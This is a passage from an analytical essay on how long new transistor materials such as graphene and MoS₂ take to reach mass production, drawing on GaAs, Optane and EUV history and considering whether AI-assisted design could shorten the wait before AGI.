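Electrons move faster in gallium arsenide than in silicon, but holes do not, so its p-type transistors were poor. It also has no natural oxide as good as silicon's to insulate the gate, and its wafers were smaller, more fragile and more expensive. Meanwhile, silicon chips became fast enough for supercomputers and were much cheaper. Gallium arsenide found a large market in radio amplifiers for phones, a use in which graphene's zero band gap is also less of a problem.

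Researchers have long considered related materials promising. In 2012 Peide Ye built transistors from stacked sheets of indium gallium arsenide. They carried about three times as much current as the best flat transistors made from the same material. In 2019 Ye and colleagues still described such channels as a possible future step, and none of TSMC's announced processes up to 2029 uses them.

A new memory can fail even after it goes on sale. Intel and Micron announced 3D XPoint in 2015 and claimed it was up to 1,000 times as fast as flash. Intel began selling it under the name Optane in 2017. It was slower than DRAM and more expensive than flash, and too few customers wanted something in between. Micron dropped it in 2021 and Intel in 2022, about three years before the memory shortage began. Better timing might have helped, as it did for HBM after a weak start. High-bandwidth flash will also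 need customers who want something between DRAM and ordinary flash, though AI inference gives it a clearer use than Optane had.

The table of intervals leaves out technologies that failed, which makes success look more likely than it was. In 1997 an industry task force ranked EUV only fourth among possible successors to DUV. According to VerWey, none of the three technologies ranked above it reached mass production. IBM, NTT and Canon gave up on X-ray lithography, ASML and Nikon abandoned electron beams because they were too slow, and ion beams also never reached production.

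The table also leaves out technologies that haven't reached mass production, such as carbon nanotube transistors. Researchers made the first of these in 1998. The 28 years since then are already longer than FinFETs took to reach mass production after Hitachi's first device.

### Dates for graphene and 2D transistors

Applying the intervals for the three transistor technologies and EUV to recent results gives these dates for volume production:

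| Starting point | At the pace of high-k gates (4 years) | From a near-final design (12–16 years) | From a first device (22–34 years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphene transistor, 2024 | 2028 | 2036–2040 | 2046–2058 |
| MoS₂ processor, 2025 | 2029 | 2037–2041 | 2047–2059 |
| Imec's 300 mm wafer of 2D transistors, 2026 | 2030 | 2038–2042 | n/a |

The last column suits graphene best because the 2024 graphene transistor fell far short of silicon, whereas Intel's 2003 transistor already outperformed ordinary silicon ones and came from a development factory. The middle column suits imec's wafer better. 2D transistors can also be dated from the first one with a single layer of MoS₂, which researchers in Switzerland reported in 2011. Adding 22 to 34 years gives 2033 to 2045, close to the range of industry forecasts in the earlier section.

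These transistors would reach AI chips some time after volume production began. TSMC began producing 7 nm chips in 2018, 5 nm in 2020 and 3 nm in 2022. Nvidia's main AI chips moved to those generations two to four years later, in 2020, 2022 and 2026. A new material might take longer to reach AI chips, since chipmakers usually start with smaller chips, where a defect ruins less silicon.

New transistor materials will almost certainly arrive too late to matter if AGI is built between 2027 and 2030. They could contribute by 2035 only if 2D transistors reached mass production far faster than FinFETs did. They are more relevant if AGI arrives in the 2040s.

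### What could shorten the wait

The past may be a poor guide because computing is now worth much more. Patel has seen AI companies sign contracts of two to three years for H100s at up to $2.40 an hour, about a dollar more than the chips cost to own and run. Customers who pay that much for an old chip might accept a new one with poor yields and a high price. Chipmakers can also afford more research than in 2005, when the industry was still recovering from the dot-com crash.

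But a shortage also gives chipmakers a reason to use their engineers and cleanrooms for products they can sell now. Extra money helped EUV, but progress was still slow. Intel, Samsung and TSMC committed $6 billion to ASML in 2012, partly to speed up EUV's development, and the first products came seven years later.

Governments can support work that companies would abandon. DARPA, the American defence research agency, spent about $1 billion on advanced lithography over 14 years. But the Department of Energy stopped funding its EUV programme in the 1990s, just as the work needed more money, and Intel had to step in. Steadier support might have saved some time. China has the strongest reason to provide steady support because it cannot buy EUV machines. It could also produce 2D chips before they could compete with TSMC's, but those chips would add little to the world's AI computing.

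AI already speeds up parts of chip design. In 2022 Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, said that moving a library of logic units to a new process used to take about ten people most of a year, and that a few GPUs could now do most of it in days. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, a system that uses language models to write and improve programs, had cut the time needed to optimise some AI software from months to days. AlphaEvolve also simplified an arithmetic circuit for a future TPU, although Google's ordinary design software found the same simplification independently. These results show faster work on individual tasks, but they don't show that AI shortens the time a new transistor takes to reach mass production.

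There is less evidence on process development. In a 2023 experiment by the equipment maker Lam Research, engineers and algorithms competed to design an etching step at the lowest cost. The best human expert spent $105,000 on simulated tests. When an expert did the early work and an algorithm finished it, the cost fell by about half. Real factories have hundreds of steps that affect one another, and real tests take longer than simulated ones.

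AI may also find better materials. A search like the one for high-k insulators could go faster if software ruled out most of the candidates in advance. Software would help less with graphene or MoS₂ channels, where researchers already know the material and are struggling with contacts, insulators and defects.

Suppose a new transistor would normally take 12 years, with three for design and the choice of materials, six for making and testing wafers, and three for equipping factories and raising output. This split is only a guess. If AI made the first part ten times as fast and halved the number of wafer tests, the total would be:

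3 ÷ 10 + 6 ÷ 2 + 3 = 6.3 years

If imec's 2026 wafer is the starting point, volume production would begin around 2032 and AI chips would follow between 2034 and 2036, just early enough to matter for the later forecasts. Speeding up design alone would save less than three years, because wafers would still need months in the factory, reliability tests would take as long as before, and equipment makers would still have to build the machines.

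Halving the wafer tests would also be a much bigger achievement than anything AI has yet demonstrated in a chip factory. An AI system that could do this across a whole manufacturing process might already be close to AGI, in which case the new transistors would arrive too late to help create AGI.
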